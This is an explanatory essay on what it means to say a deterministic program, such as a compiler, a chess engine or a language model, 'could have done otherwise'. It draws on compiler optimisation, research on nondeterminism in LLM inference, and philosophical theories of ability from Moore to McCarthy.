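# "Could have done otherwise" for deterministic programs, and what it means to say an AI system can do something

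## The problem: one program, one starting condition, one output

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same complete starting condition. People nevertheless talk about such programs as if other outputs had been possible. A commentator might say that a chess program could have castled, or an engineer might say that a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, can write a proof that it did not write. Philosophers have long asked how "could have done otherwise" can be true of a person in a deterministic world. The same question arises for programs, where it is easier to investigate because anyone with a copy can change something and run the program again. The answer depends on what "could" means, and on some meanings the word carries no information.

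### A compiler and a multiplication

A compiler is a good first example because few people would say it has a mind. Programmers write in languages such as C, which people can read, while processors carry out only very simple numbered instructions. A compiler is a program that translates the programmer's code into those instructions. Several sequences of instructions will often do the same job, and the compiler's makers have built in rules for picking a fast one.

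When a line of code multiplies a number by 8, the processor can do this by moving the number's binary digits three places to the left. Each place doubles the number, just as moving a decimal number's digits one place to the left multiplies it by ten, so binary 101 (five) becomes 101000 (forty). Processors have an instruction for this move, the shift, which usually takes less time than a general multiplication. According to a comment in the code of LLVM, an open-source toolkit on which many compilers rely, multiplications by a constant power of two become shifts. This rule applies to intermediate code, an internal form between the programmer's language and the processor's. The final instructions also depend on the processor. In *Multiplying with a constant*, Godbolt (2025) looked at the instructions for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Multiplying by 2, 3 or 4 mostly gave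 "lea", an instruction that can add and do small multiplications in one step. Multiplying by 16 gave a shift, and multiplying by 522 gave a real multiply instruction.

Suppose a compiler compiles a multiplication by 8 into a shift instruction. Most programmers would presumably say that it could have output a multiply instruction instead, since it does so for a slightly different line of code, but that it could not have written a sonnet, since nothing in a compiler composes verse. Yet it did neither on this run, and if it is deterministic, it would do neither however often someone repeated the run.

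### What has to stay the same

The starting condition of a run is everything the run begins with apart from the program text: the input, the settings, any stored state and the random seed. It is easy to overlook part of the starting condition, and then a deterministic program looks erratic. The clock belongs to it, for example, because C programs may contain markers that the compiler replaces with the current date and time (LLVM Project, 2019). According to the same blog post, LLVM's tools give deterministic output with the right settings but not necessarily by default. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* describes a less visible case, in which a compiler orders an internal table by a seed taken from memory addresses, which the operating system shuffles at every run. *Non-deterministic Compilers?*, a post on John Regehr's blog, describes compilers with memory bugs that translated a file correctly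 once and then, from the same file, produced a program that crashed or gave wrong answers.

If the starting condition includes the clock and the memory layout, such compilers can produce only one output. Programs that write their results in the order their parallel threads finish are a harder case. That order depends on tiny timing differences in the hardware, so such a program counts as deterministic only if the starting condition also includes the physical machine.

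Apparent randomness is usually no exception either. A program computes its apparently random choices from a number called a random seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. An argument about whether programmers can trust generated code provides an example. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, contrasts compilers, which are deterministic and preserve the meaning of the code, with language models, which it calls nondeterministic by design. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an undated blog post, rejects that kind of contrast. A compiler could pick at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value and be just as useful, and a language model can repeat itself exactly. With the seed set to 42, a small Llama model gave the same one-sentence story about a broken robot on both of the runs that the post prints. Without a seed,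 the story changed. Neither post asks what a program could have done otherwise, but the variety in the stories came from a number that the user can hold fixed.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the constant had been 522, the compiler would have produced a multiply instruction". On the standard analysis, which List (2022) sets out in *Special-science counterfactuals*, the statement is true if its second half holds in all the nearest possible worlds where its first half holds. Possible worlds are complete alternatives to the actual world, and the nearest are those that resemble it most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these "would" statements from "might" statements, and philosophers disagree about exactly how the two are related. List points out that deterministic laws create a problem for the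 analysis, because given everything that came before, the first half could never have been true. This is less of a problem for a program and its input, because anyone can change the constant to 522 and compile without working out which world with a 522 in it is nearest.

### Four places where something might have been different

The counterfactual about 522 changes the input. Beckers (2026), writing on counterfactuals for language models, gives the general form of a question about input: given input x and output y, what might the output have been if the input had been some other x*? Most people would also think of changing the settings, which can matter as much as the input. If Godbolt's 522 stays in place but the user names an old 32-bit Pentium as the target processor, the compiler goes back to shifts and additions, because multiplication was slower on those chips.

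Something may also change in the middle of a run. Suppose an engineer pauses the compiler just after it has checked whether the constant is a power of two, and changes the stored "yes" to "no". The compiler then leaves the multiplication as it is, even though the constant is 8 and the compiler's code is unchanged. Setting one variable by hand while leaving the rest of the mechanism as it was is called an intervention. *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines the operation for deterministic programs, using Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) as the illustration. The engineer has put the compiler into a state that no input would produce, with an 8 in one place and "not a power of two" in another. Such experiments are good evidence of how the parts of a program depend on one another, but weaker evidence of what the program does in use. They can also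 be done inside programs that compare several alternatives before selecting one, and those programs support a separate meaning of "could".

The program text itself might have been different. If someone deletes LLVM's rule about powers of two, the multiplication by 8 passes through that stage unchanged. In a language model, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) belong with the program text because they stay the same from one run to the next. Beckers likewise separates questions about a changed input from questions about changed parameters, which Ravfogel and colleagues have studied.

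The program's text also has a history. LLVM's developers presumably wrote their rule because shifts were faster than multiplications. If chip designers had made multiplication equally fast decades ago, the developers might never have written the rule, and the compiler would now output a multiply instruction for 8. This is a claim about both what the compiler would do with a different text and how the text would have come to be different. We can check the first part by running the edited compiler, but the second requires evidence about the engineers, their priorities and the chips available to them.

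### How "could" becomes empty

*P*(*s*) is the output of a program *P* from a starting condition *s*. The compiler *P* began from one starting condition, *s*₀, and *P*(*s*₀) was a shift.

Suppose that "the compiler could have given X" means that it gives X with everything held fixed, including the starting condition, the run, the text and the past. Since *P*(*s*₀) is a shift, the claim is false for every X other than the shift. It is as false of the multiply instruction as of the sonnet. This reading has some appeal because it seems to be the strict one, allowing no change of circumstances. But we can tell that the claim is false without examining the compiler, just by knowing that the program is deterministic and that it gave something else.

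Suppose instead that "could" requires only that some change, anywhere, would produce X. For any finite text X, there is a short program that prints X and stops. If LLVM's developers had written such a program for the sonnet and given it their compiler's name, then by this standard the compiler "could have" written the sonnet. Every claim of this kind is then true, and again we can establish it without examining the compiler. A commenter named poke made a similar complaint under Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), an essay on choice in a deterministic world. One can insist that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, poke wrote, but this only means that it could be elsewhere if Mars were different, which "gets you exactly nothing".

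Each of these is a trivial reading of "could", meaning that it makes claims that a program could have done otherwise either all false or all true. Allowing only one thing to change, such as the input, does not always avoid this problem. If any input may replace the actual one, a programmer can paste the sonnet into the source code as quoted text, and the compiler will copy it into the finished program. The problem is worse for language models, which will copy out most texts that a user gives them. Copying a sonnet is not writing one, but excluding copying already restricts which inputs count.

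So a useful meaning of "could" has to allow some changes and exclude others. Under such a meaning, the answer in the two compiler cases should be yes for the multiply instruction and no for the sonnet, because people use the word to draw that distinction.

Its verdicts also should not depend on ignorance. Someone who has never seen the inside of a compiler may say that it could output anything, and mean only that they cannot rule anything out. Poke took the possibilities in Yudkowsky's essay to be of this kind: a person who knows no celestial mechanics might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit at any time, and a lesson in astronomy would correct them. This seems right for Mars, but it fits the compiler much less well. An engineer who has read every line of the program still has a use for the distinction between the multiply instruction and the sonnet, and reading the code will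 have made her more certain of it.

Finally, there has to be a way to check. LLVM's automated tests include a function that multiplies a number by 2, and the test fails unless the compiler turns the multiplication into a shift by one place. Compiling the line with 522 is the same sort of check. Tom McCabe, another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, showed that claims about what never happens can also be checked against present facts. Yudkowsky had asked what state of the world separates "there are three apples on the table, and there could be four" from "there are three apples on the table, and there couldn't be four". McCabe answered that the first could describe an ordinary kitchen table, and the second a table with wires running to a pressure-sensitive detonator. An inspector would find the wires, even though both tables hold three apples.

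### Why the same question brings different answers

A language model also produces one output from one starting condition, even though the same question typed twice usually gets two different answers. The program reads the prompt (the text that the user supplies) and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampler uses these scores and a pseudo-random number to pick one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Given the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed, every step has a single result. One of the settings, the temperature, controls how often the sampler departs from the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks that token, so the seed has no effect.

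Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define this formally. A serving system is deterministic if any two requests to the same model, with the same configuration, prompt and initial sampler state, produce bit-identical scores and the same tokens at every position both runs reach. They prove that their own system meets this definition by working forward one token at a time. If the texts so far are equal, the scores are equal. Equal scores and equal sampler states give the same next token and next sampler state, so the texts remain equal.

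Ordinary systems fall well short of this. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025) sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

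The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. He argues that the previously common explanation, that graphics chips add partial sums in whatever order their cores finish, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gives the same bits every time, and the calculations a model normally runs to produce a token do not depend on which core finishes first.

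The batch in which a request is processed does vary. Servers process many users' requests together, and the arithmetic routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. For a single request, two cores share the work and the chip computes (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests, there is enough work to keep the cores busy without splitting a sum, so one core adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The results may differ in the last digits. When two tokens have almost the same score, those digits can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the output is then generated from a different text.

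On He's account, the server as a whole is still deterministic, because exactly the same requests from all its users would produce the same answers. But no single user sees the other users' requests, so they are a hidden part of the starting condition, as the clock was for the compiler. The hardware is another hidden part. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics chips also change a model's answers. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference near the beginning can grow over the many steps that follow.

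When He switched to routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These routines are slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when one of eleven requests required deterministic output. That may be why operators in early 2026 used the technique mostly for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast routines, process each prompt by itself, and then pad every batch to one fixed size. Their system handles 15 to 324% more work than one with order-preserving routines. Qin and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has built order-preserving routines into the training of its V4 model.

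The guarantees remain narrow, though. Zhao and colleagues promise the same answer regardless of what other requests are running, but not across different hardware or software versions. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on the small model Gemma3-4B, and all four configurations produced mismatched scores in every category of test. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and lets them set a seed and see a "fingerprint" of the system to track changes.

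A user who asked about Feynman and read "Queens, New York" can therefore say that the model could have written "New York City", meaning that the output could have changed with the same weights, prompt and settings if a different number of people had been using the server at that moment. Changes in server load never produced a sonnet in He's experiment, where every answer opened with the same 102 tokens of biography, and the user would have had to ask for a sonnet to get one.

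## "It would have, if it had tried"

In *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore compared what a person did with the other things the person could have done, and he wanted a sense of "could" that would apply even if everything has a cause. He pointed out that people constantly distinguish things that could have happened but didn't from things that could not have happened. He had neither walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning nor run two miles in five, but only the walk was within his powers. Similarly, a cat that spends the afternoon on the ground could still have climbed a tree, unlike a dog. The multiply instruction and the sonnet differ in the same way. Moore accepted that if everything has a cause, then in one sense of the word nothing else could have happened, but he thought it plainly false that this was the only sense.

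He suggested that "I could have" is often short for "I would have, if I had chosen". A steamer that can make 20 knots doesn't make choices, so in its case he substituted the choice of the men on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the usual modern form of this conditional analysis: a person has the ability to do X if and only if she would do X if she tried to.

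Determinism rules out a different action after exactly the same past. The conditional describes a case in which the choice before the action was different, so both can be true. Similarly, knowing that *P*(*s*₀) is a shift doesn't settle what the compiler produces from another starting condition. Moore thought that people who miss this confuse "it was bound to happen" with "it would have happened whatever anyone chose". A man who commits a crime would often have avoided it if he had chosen to, while a man who catches a disease would often have caught it whatever he chose. Both events may have been equally inevitable, but blame and punishment can discourage crimes and not infections, because only the crime depended on a choice.

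None of this settles whether the criminal could have chosen differently, since according to *Ethics* the conditional would hold even if nobody ever could have. Moore offered two senses in which people can choose differently. A person might have made the other choice if he had made an effort to, and nobody could be certain beforehand that he would not make that choice. But the first sense only raises the question of whether he could have made the effort. The second depends on what people happen to know, and an engineer who has worked out in advance what a program will do has no such uncertainty. Moore was left unsure whether free will requires more than this.

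### The man who could not try

Moore's successors argued about which verb the analysis should use. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts their reasons for giving up "choose": people do some things without choosing them first, and choosing can get in the way of a skilled performance. Many settled on "try". Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer then raised an objection that most philosophers took to be fatal. In Lehrer's version ("Cans without Ifs", 1968), someone offers a man a bowl of red candy. The man, whom later authors call Larry, takes none because he has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood. The argument runs as follows.

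1. If Larry had tried to take a red candy, he would have taken one.
2. Larry was unable to try to take one.
3. Larry could take one only by trying to.
4. So Larry was unable to take one.
5. But by the conditional analysis, the truth of (1) makes him able to take one.

Lehrer's objection works even if Larry is hypothetical. If (1), (2) and (3) can all be true together, the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability, so the analysis is wrong.

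Premise (1) sounds odd, since one might expect the phobia to stop Larry. But on the standard account of counterfactuals, we look at the nearest world in which he tries, and he presumably has no phobia there. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) are not completely convinced that this is right for Larry. They also mention Len, a man in a coma. Len would have to be awake to try to take a walk, and once awake he would manage it, but it seems false that he can take one. In both cases, supposing that the person tries removes what disables him.

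Another reply is that Larry is physically able to take the candy and lacks only the psychological ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the ordinary notion of ability covers both, which seems right, since nobody would ask Larry to clear away the bowl. Donald Davidson proposed replacing "try" with having beliefs and desires that make the action reasonable. This does not help either, because Larry cannot have the desire.

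The analysis also fails in the opposite direction. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was presumably able to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but Mandelkern and colleagues point out that if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally.

### Abilities that something blocks

Similar trouble arises with properties that have nothing to do with minds. A crystal glass is fragile, which seems to mean that it would break if someone struck it. A glass stuffed with styrofoam would not break, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the styrofoam a mask. They use the term fink for something that removes the property at the moment of testing, as when a glass would turn to steel just before the blow landed. People's abilities can be masked too. Nelson, in *Breakin’ the Law*, imagines himself up to his neck in quicksand.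 He would fail if he tried to turn a cartwheel, but he still knows how to do one.

In the 2000s, Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara concluded from such cases that the idea behind the old analysis of ability might be sound. Conditionals fail even for glass, so the analysis may have failed because of a general defect in conditionals. They explained abilities directly as dispositions, the family of properties to which fragility belongs. In Fara's version, a person has the ability to do X in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to do X when, in those circumstances, she tries to. This keeps ability compatible with determinism. As Jaster explains in *Agents’ Abilities* (2020), something can have a disposition even if it is already determined that the disposition will not show itself. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes the view as "first and foremost a compatibilist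 theory about free will", meaning that free will and determinism can both be real.

Randolph Clarke objected in 2009 that the dispositional theory leaves out what is up to the person. Suppose that something would stop me from doing X if I tried, and that I have no say in whether it is there. I may keep my general capacity, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity", and in an ordinary sense I am unable to do X. Kearl and Wallace similarly object in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that a disposition concerns how an agent is put together, and that we learn little from it about what she controls on a particular occasion. Larry's case is also a difficulty for the theory. Fara thought his account could deal with such cases, but Clarke doubted it. Vetter and Jaster (2017) conclude in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the theory shares some of the problems of the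 conditional analysis.

Defenders of dispositions can reply that Clarke is talking about a different kind of ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet or ball, can serve in the sense that she has learned how and has often done it. This is a general ability. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability to serve then and there. In Kittle's example, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. He has the general ability to swim but not the specific one, and nobody would blame him for failing to save the child.

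The reply saves the dispositional account by narrowing its scope. But "could have done otherwise" is usually a question about a particular occasion, and on that occasion a general ability may be as useless as Ben's. Nelson, developing an argument of Vihvelin's, shows that an incompatibilist (someone who thinks that determinism excludes free will) can grant that determinism leaves everyone's abilities intact but claim that it takes away every opportunity to use them differently. A person in a deterministic world would have acted otherwise only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, and the person controls neither, just as Nelson does not control the quicksand.

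This gives "opportunity" a very demanding meaning. If Ben sits on the bank with his hands free and does nothing, most people would say he had an opportunity he lacked in the chair. By the incompatibilist's standard, he had none in either case. Applied to programs, the same standard leads back to the reading on which no program could ever have given another output. An incompatibilist might not mind, since she is asking what freedom requires, and programs such as compilers don't need to be free.

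### Luck and the dartboard

Suppose that Clem plays darts well enough to hit the board reliably, but cannot control which part of it she hits. Santorio uses this example, which comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. Clem is able to hit the top half or the bottom half, but it seems wrong to say that she is able to hit the top half, and equally wrong to say that she is able to hit the bottom half. By contrast, if it is possible that the dart lands in the top half or the bottom half, then at least one of these is possible. So being able to do something requires more than that it could happen, and a dart that lands in the top half by luck does not show that Clem was able to put it there.

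The conditional analysis handles part of this. When a small child who hardly ever reaches the dartboard says she can hit the bull's-eye, it is at best unclear that she would hit it if she tried. But suppose she tries and hits it by a fluke. The actual world is nearest to itself, so the nearest world in which she tries is the actual one, where she succeeds, and the conditional is true. The analysis then counts her fluke as an ability, just as it counts the golfer's miss as an inability.

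Jaster avoids both mistakes by counting more than one case. On her view, slightly simplified, a person can do X if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. Clem hits the board in nearly all such situations and the top half in far fewer. One missed putt hardly affects a golfer's proportion. Context determines how high the proportion must be and which situations are relevant.

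Santorio's own solution needs no intentions, which makes it more promising for programs. It requires, roughly, that some state of the thing be causally sufficient for the result in suitable background circumstances. He models an expert thrower with variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no: *I* (she intends to throw), *M* (she makes the correct movement), *C* (the circumstances are favourable) and *T* (she hits the target). The equations are *M* = *I* and *T* = min(*C*, *M*). If *C* is 1, setting *I* to 1 makes *T* 1. For a beginner, *M* also depends on other factors, so the intention is not enough. The same test covers things without intentions, such as steel that is able to withstand great pressure and coal that is able to burn without smoke.

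Consider a program that uses its random seed to pick one of the legal moves in a chess position. The program and the position are sufficient for a legal move, but not for castling, which happens only with certain seeds. So if the seed belongs to the background, the program is in Clem's situation: it can make a legal move, but when it castles, it does so by luck. If the seed is part of the program's state, then some states of the program are sufficient for castling, and it can castle. The blog post *Ability, control, and chance* is similarly hesitant about a machine that fires darts in random directions. It is "somewhat tempted" to say that the machine can hit the bull's-eye, perhaps because picking a direction at random looks like a kind of decision, and is unsure when the direction is fixed and the chance comes from the wind.

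### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues revived the conditional analysis by allowing the person to try something other than X. On their account, someone can do X if and only if there is some practically available action A such that, if she tried to do A, she would do X. The man who breathes abnormally when he attends to his breathing can still breathe normally, because he would do so if he tried to start work on a paper. An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of not doing X. Larry could not reasonably decide to take a candy, so he is unable to take one, even if he would succeed if he tried.

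Knowledge also matters. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and does not know that the seventh is the one that wins a prize. If she tried to press the seventh button she would win, but it does not seem clearly true that she can win. A bystander who knows the answer might still say, "She can win; she just has to press number seven." Mandelkern and colleagues accept both judgments, because they let what counts as "available" depend either on what Lizzie knows or on all the facts. They say that someone who cannot remove a mask, such as the bubble wrap around a vase, lacks the specific ability to break the vase now but keeps the general ability. They explain the general ability as having the specific ability in enough normal situations.

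Kittle replies that Larry might not know about his phobia. Larry could then deliberate about the candy, reasonably decide in favour of taking one, and still be unable to try. Kearl and Wallace reach the same result with a patient whose well-meaning therapist has misled her about her condition. Appealing to the facts instead of the patient's beliefs would mean relying on a fact about her abilities.

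Kittle thinks this problem is unavoidable. To try to take a candy is to do whatever one thinks taking it requires, such as reaching out a hand, and that is already acting. So asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. If the added condition does not specify when a person can try, cases like Larry's will return. A condition that does specify this is already a theory of what people can do, which makes the conditional superfluous. Chisholm's own repair, from 1967, required that nothing be causally sufficient for the person's not trying. Kittle finds this too weak in a world with chance. For a deterministic program it is much too strong, because whenever the program does not try something, the earlier state of the run was sufficient for its not trying.

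Mandelkern and colleagues do not claim to explain ability without relying on the notion of ability, and a circular account can still be informative. Someone who knows which actions are open to Lizzie learns something when told that one of them would win. Kearl and Wallace accept this but point out that such an account assumes the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm. With people, we usually have some idea of what these basic actions are before we apply the account.

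### What a program could try

A simple sorting routine passes through a list repeatedly, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stops after a pass with no swaps. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. Could it have returned 3, 2, 1? On the conditional analysis, that depends on what it would have done if it had tried to. But the routine has no variable that stores an aim, so there is nothing we could change to make it try. A routine that sorts numbers in descending order would be a different program, and supposing that this one had "tried" to do the same is like supposing that Len is awake.

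One could say more loosely that the routine tries to put numbers in ascending order. If an engineer moves two numbers out of place between passes, later passes put them back, which looks a little like persistence. Mandelkern and colleagues are willing to say that a flower tries to follow the sun, and this use of "tries" seems no worse. But in this sense the routine only ever tries to do what it does anyway, so the conditional means only that the routine works and gives no information about descending order.

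Perhaps someone other than the program can do the trying. Mandelkern and colleagues take "this elevator can carry three thousand pounds" to mean that enough normal people are in a position to load it and press the button, and that if they try, it carries the load. Moore had likewise explained what his steamer could do in terms of its crew. Kittle objects that an asteroid heading for the Earth can cause a mass extinction even if no human action would make it do so, but most programs, unlike the asteroid, have users. A sorting routine with a setting for descending order would have returned 3, 2, 1 if its user had chosen that setting.

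This is not enough for the compiler, which, like the sorting routine, has no aim of its own to vary. The stored "yes" that an engineer can change to "no" is only a record about the number 8. The programmer would get a multiply instruction if she tried, by changing the constant, but she would also get the sonnet if she tried, by pasting it in. We still need a reason to allow the first change and exclude the second, and the notion of trying does not supply one.

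The distinction between general and specific ability is more useful here. The compiler has the general ability to output multiply instructions, since it does so for many ordinary lines of code, and it keeps this ability while compiling a multiplication by 8. Masks have a counterpart too. Some small processors have no multiply instruction, and naming one as the target prevents the compiler from producing any, without changing the rules that produce them for other processors. However, the speaker decides which conditions count as normal. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while heavy metal is playing, and Marty, who needs classical music, and he doubts that there are any normal conditions for memorising cards. The compiler's treatment of 522 depends on whether the target is a recent x86 chip or an old Pentium, and neither target is normal for every purpose.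 A general ability also leaves open whether the compiler could have output a multiply instruction on the run with the 8.

A chess program comes closer to having something we could call trying. Suppose it scores each legal move, stores the highest-scoring move in a variable, and plays whatever move is in the variable. On this occasion it moved a knight when castling was legal. If an engineer had stopped the program just before it played and written castling into the variable, it would have castled. So if storing a move counts as trying to play it, the program would have castled if it had tried. The same is true of every other legal move, including those that lose the queen, but not of illegal moves, provided the program checks for legality before it plays. The conditional analysis therefore does at least distinguish between some of the outputs the program did not give.

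But a chess program can have Larry's problem. Suppose its makers mistakenly gave castling such a low score that it always comes last. Whenever castling is legal, the king could instead move one square in the same direction, so the unaltered program will never castle. The engineer can still write castling into the variable and watch the program castle. This makes Lehrer's first premise easier to accept than it was for Larry, because she has left the low score in place and does not have to imagine the nearest world without it. She can also check Lehrer's second premise. To find out whether the program can "try" to castle, she has to look for a starting condition from which it stores castling by itself. If she finds one, the program will castle from there, and she does not need the conditional to show that it can castle.

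## Options that the program itself considers

The chess program with the mistaken score never castles, but whenever castling is legal, it computes a score for castling and compares it with the scores of the other moves. On one view, a program could have done X if X was one of its options, meaning an action that it represented and evaluated while computing which action to take. By this definition, the chess program could have castled whenever castling was legal. The claim is about the run that actually took place, so it can be true without any change to the past or the starting condition. The view also excludes many actions, such as writing a sonnet, because chess programs don't evaluate them.

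### Marking states as reachable

Yudkowsky was answering people who say that a machine cannot make choices "because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did". He set himself the task of explaining "could" without words such as "can", "possible" and "able", and he did so with a simple planning program of a kind that dates from the early days of AI. The programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. One way for it to find a plan is to search forward:

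1. It labels the starting state "reachable from START".
2. It takes a state with that label and works out where each action would lead from there.
3. It gives the resulting states the same label and records the actions that led to them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the goal has the label, and then outputs the recorded actions.

The label carries over from individual steps to a sequence of them. For example, a driver who knows how to get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can plan the whole trip without leaving home.

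The planner treats every action on its list as available from the outset, and it labels an action's result as reachable without first proving that it will perform the action. In Yudkowsky's example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window. The planner assumes the first "can" and derives the second from it. It has little alternative, because the action it performs depends on a search it hasn't finished.

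A planner can also rule out states. Yudkowsky shows three boards, each with one square missing and 24 squares left, and asks which of them 12 dominoes can cover. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover a board with unequal numbers of the two. Only the third board has equal numbers, which rules out the other two without a long search through arrangements.

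Yudkowsky thinks that people who worry about determinism treat their own actions like the first two boards, marking all but one as ruled out because only one will happen. Unlike the colouring argument, determinism gives the planner no reason to stop searching, because it implies that there will be a single output without identifying which one. A planner that ruled out every action but one in advance would have nothing to compare.

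Yudkowsky's full version of the claim is "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". This resembles Moore's conditional, but his description of the planner also explains where the alternatives come from. He imagines NonSuicidalGuy, whose decision process will never select jumping off a cliff. On Yudkowsky's view, NonSuicidalGuy could jump, because jumping is among his actions, even though it is impossible that he will hit the ground. Many defenders of the conditional would be troubled by this result, but Yudkowsky accepts it. Likewise, the chess program that always ranks castling last could have castled. On this view, we don't need to ask how different the program would have had to be to castle, which is the question another commenter in the same discussion preferred.

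Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses uncertainty. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that there is some chance of one, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would describe an unusual power.

### Legal moves and compared moves

The AI researcher David McAllester made a similar point three years before Yudkowsky's essay, in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He compares a person who hasn't yet decided between two options with a chess computer that hasn't finished its calculation. The computer's move is already determined, but the computer still has options. He suggests that "The computer could move pawn to king four" is true if "could" means that the move is a legal option for it. A commenter using the name Homin replied that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going one way or another.

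The rock is not much of a problem for McAllester, because no rules make some of its paths legal and others illegal. A greater difficulty is that legality depends on the rules of chess and the position, not on the program. A program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order has as many legal moves as a world champion would in the same position. McAllester describes a program that works out the consequences of each move, but his definition doesn't require it to do so.

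John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, put the comparison into the definition. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the mechanism that produces an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the preferred consequences and performs it. For two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in a situation *s*, the rule is:

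*Choose*(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the actor prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

*Result* gives the situation that would follow from an action. It does not determine which action happens, so McCarthy calls the theory of *Result* non-deterministic. Adding the rule for *Choose* makes the whole theory deterministic. His example is greedy John, who prefers more money to less. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million. It follows logically that he takes the first, and this conclusion depends on the premise about the second, which he does not take.

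McCarthy calls this free will, and he says that chess programs have it while almost all other programs don't. One can accept his account of options without accepting that label. His account leaves out praise and blame, and it doesn't require the program to know that it is choosing.

The same structure works for any number of actions. The program has a list of actions, estimates a payoff for each, and outputs the one with the highest estimate. However, a programmer can put any action on the list, including one the program cannot perform. Suppose a chess program's list includes "move the king to any empty square", and the program scores this action, but the part of the program that makes the moves rejects it. The program has represented and evaluated the action, but it could not have performed it. An option therefore supports a "could" claim only if the program would have performed the action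 had it scored highest. An engineer can test this by raising the action's score above the others and letting the program continue.

### Cutting the output line

In work begun much earlier, McCarthy defined "can" without requiring any comparison. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to build a program that acts by proving that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They modelled the world as a system of connected automata, simple machines each with a next state that depends only on its present state and the signals it receives from the others.

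McCarthy (2000) presents a revised version of the definition, which replaces the signals on an automaton's output lines with signals supplied from outside. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of these outside signals would eventually produce it, whether or not the automaton will actually send that sequence.

His example has three automata, all starting in state 0. Automaton 2 keeps a running total. At each step it adds the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, and automaton 3 always sends 0. The total therefore goes from 0 to 2 at the first step and never falls, so it is never 1.

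If we disconnect automaton 1 and send a 1 along its line at the first step, the total becomes 1. So automaton 1 can make the total 1, but it won't. If we disconnect automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2, and the total after the first step is 2 plus twice whatever we send. Signals are non-negative whole numbers, so the total is at least 2, and automaton 3 cannot make it 1. The definition therefore makes some claims about unperformed actions true and others false in a completely deterministic system.

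Automaton 1 follows a fixed rule and compares nothing, and any other device on the same line would have the same abilities. McCarthy accepts that "can" in this sense depends on an automaton's place in the system, not on its internals. He thinks this is roughly the right notion for a robot to use when deciding what to do, since the robot has not yet computed its output and needs to know what each possible output would cause. If he is right, the two definitions fit together, because the 2005 account requires a planner to actually work out what the 1969 definition describes about its actions.

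Other automata may also send signals, as an opponent does in chess. McCarthy offers two ways to handle this. We can require a single fixed sequence of outputs that succeeds whatever the others do, or we can let the outputs depend on what the automaton receives. A chess player with a forced checkmate in five moves usually has to respond to her opponent's replies to deliver it, so she can win in the second sense but generally not in the first.

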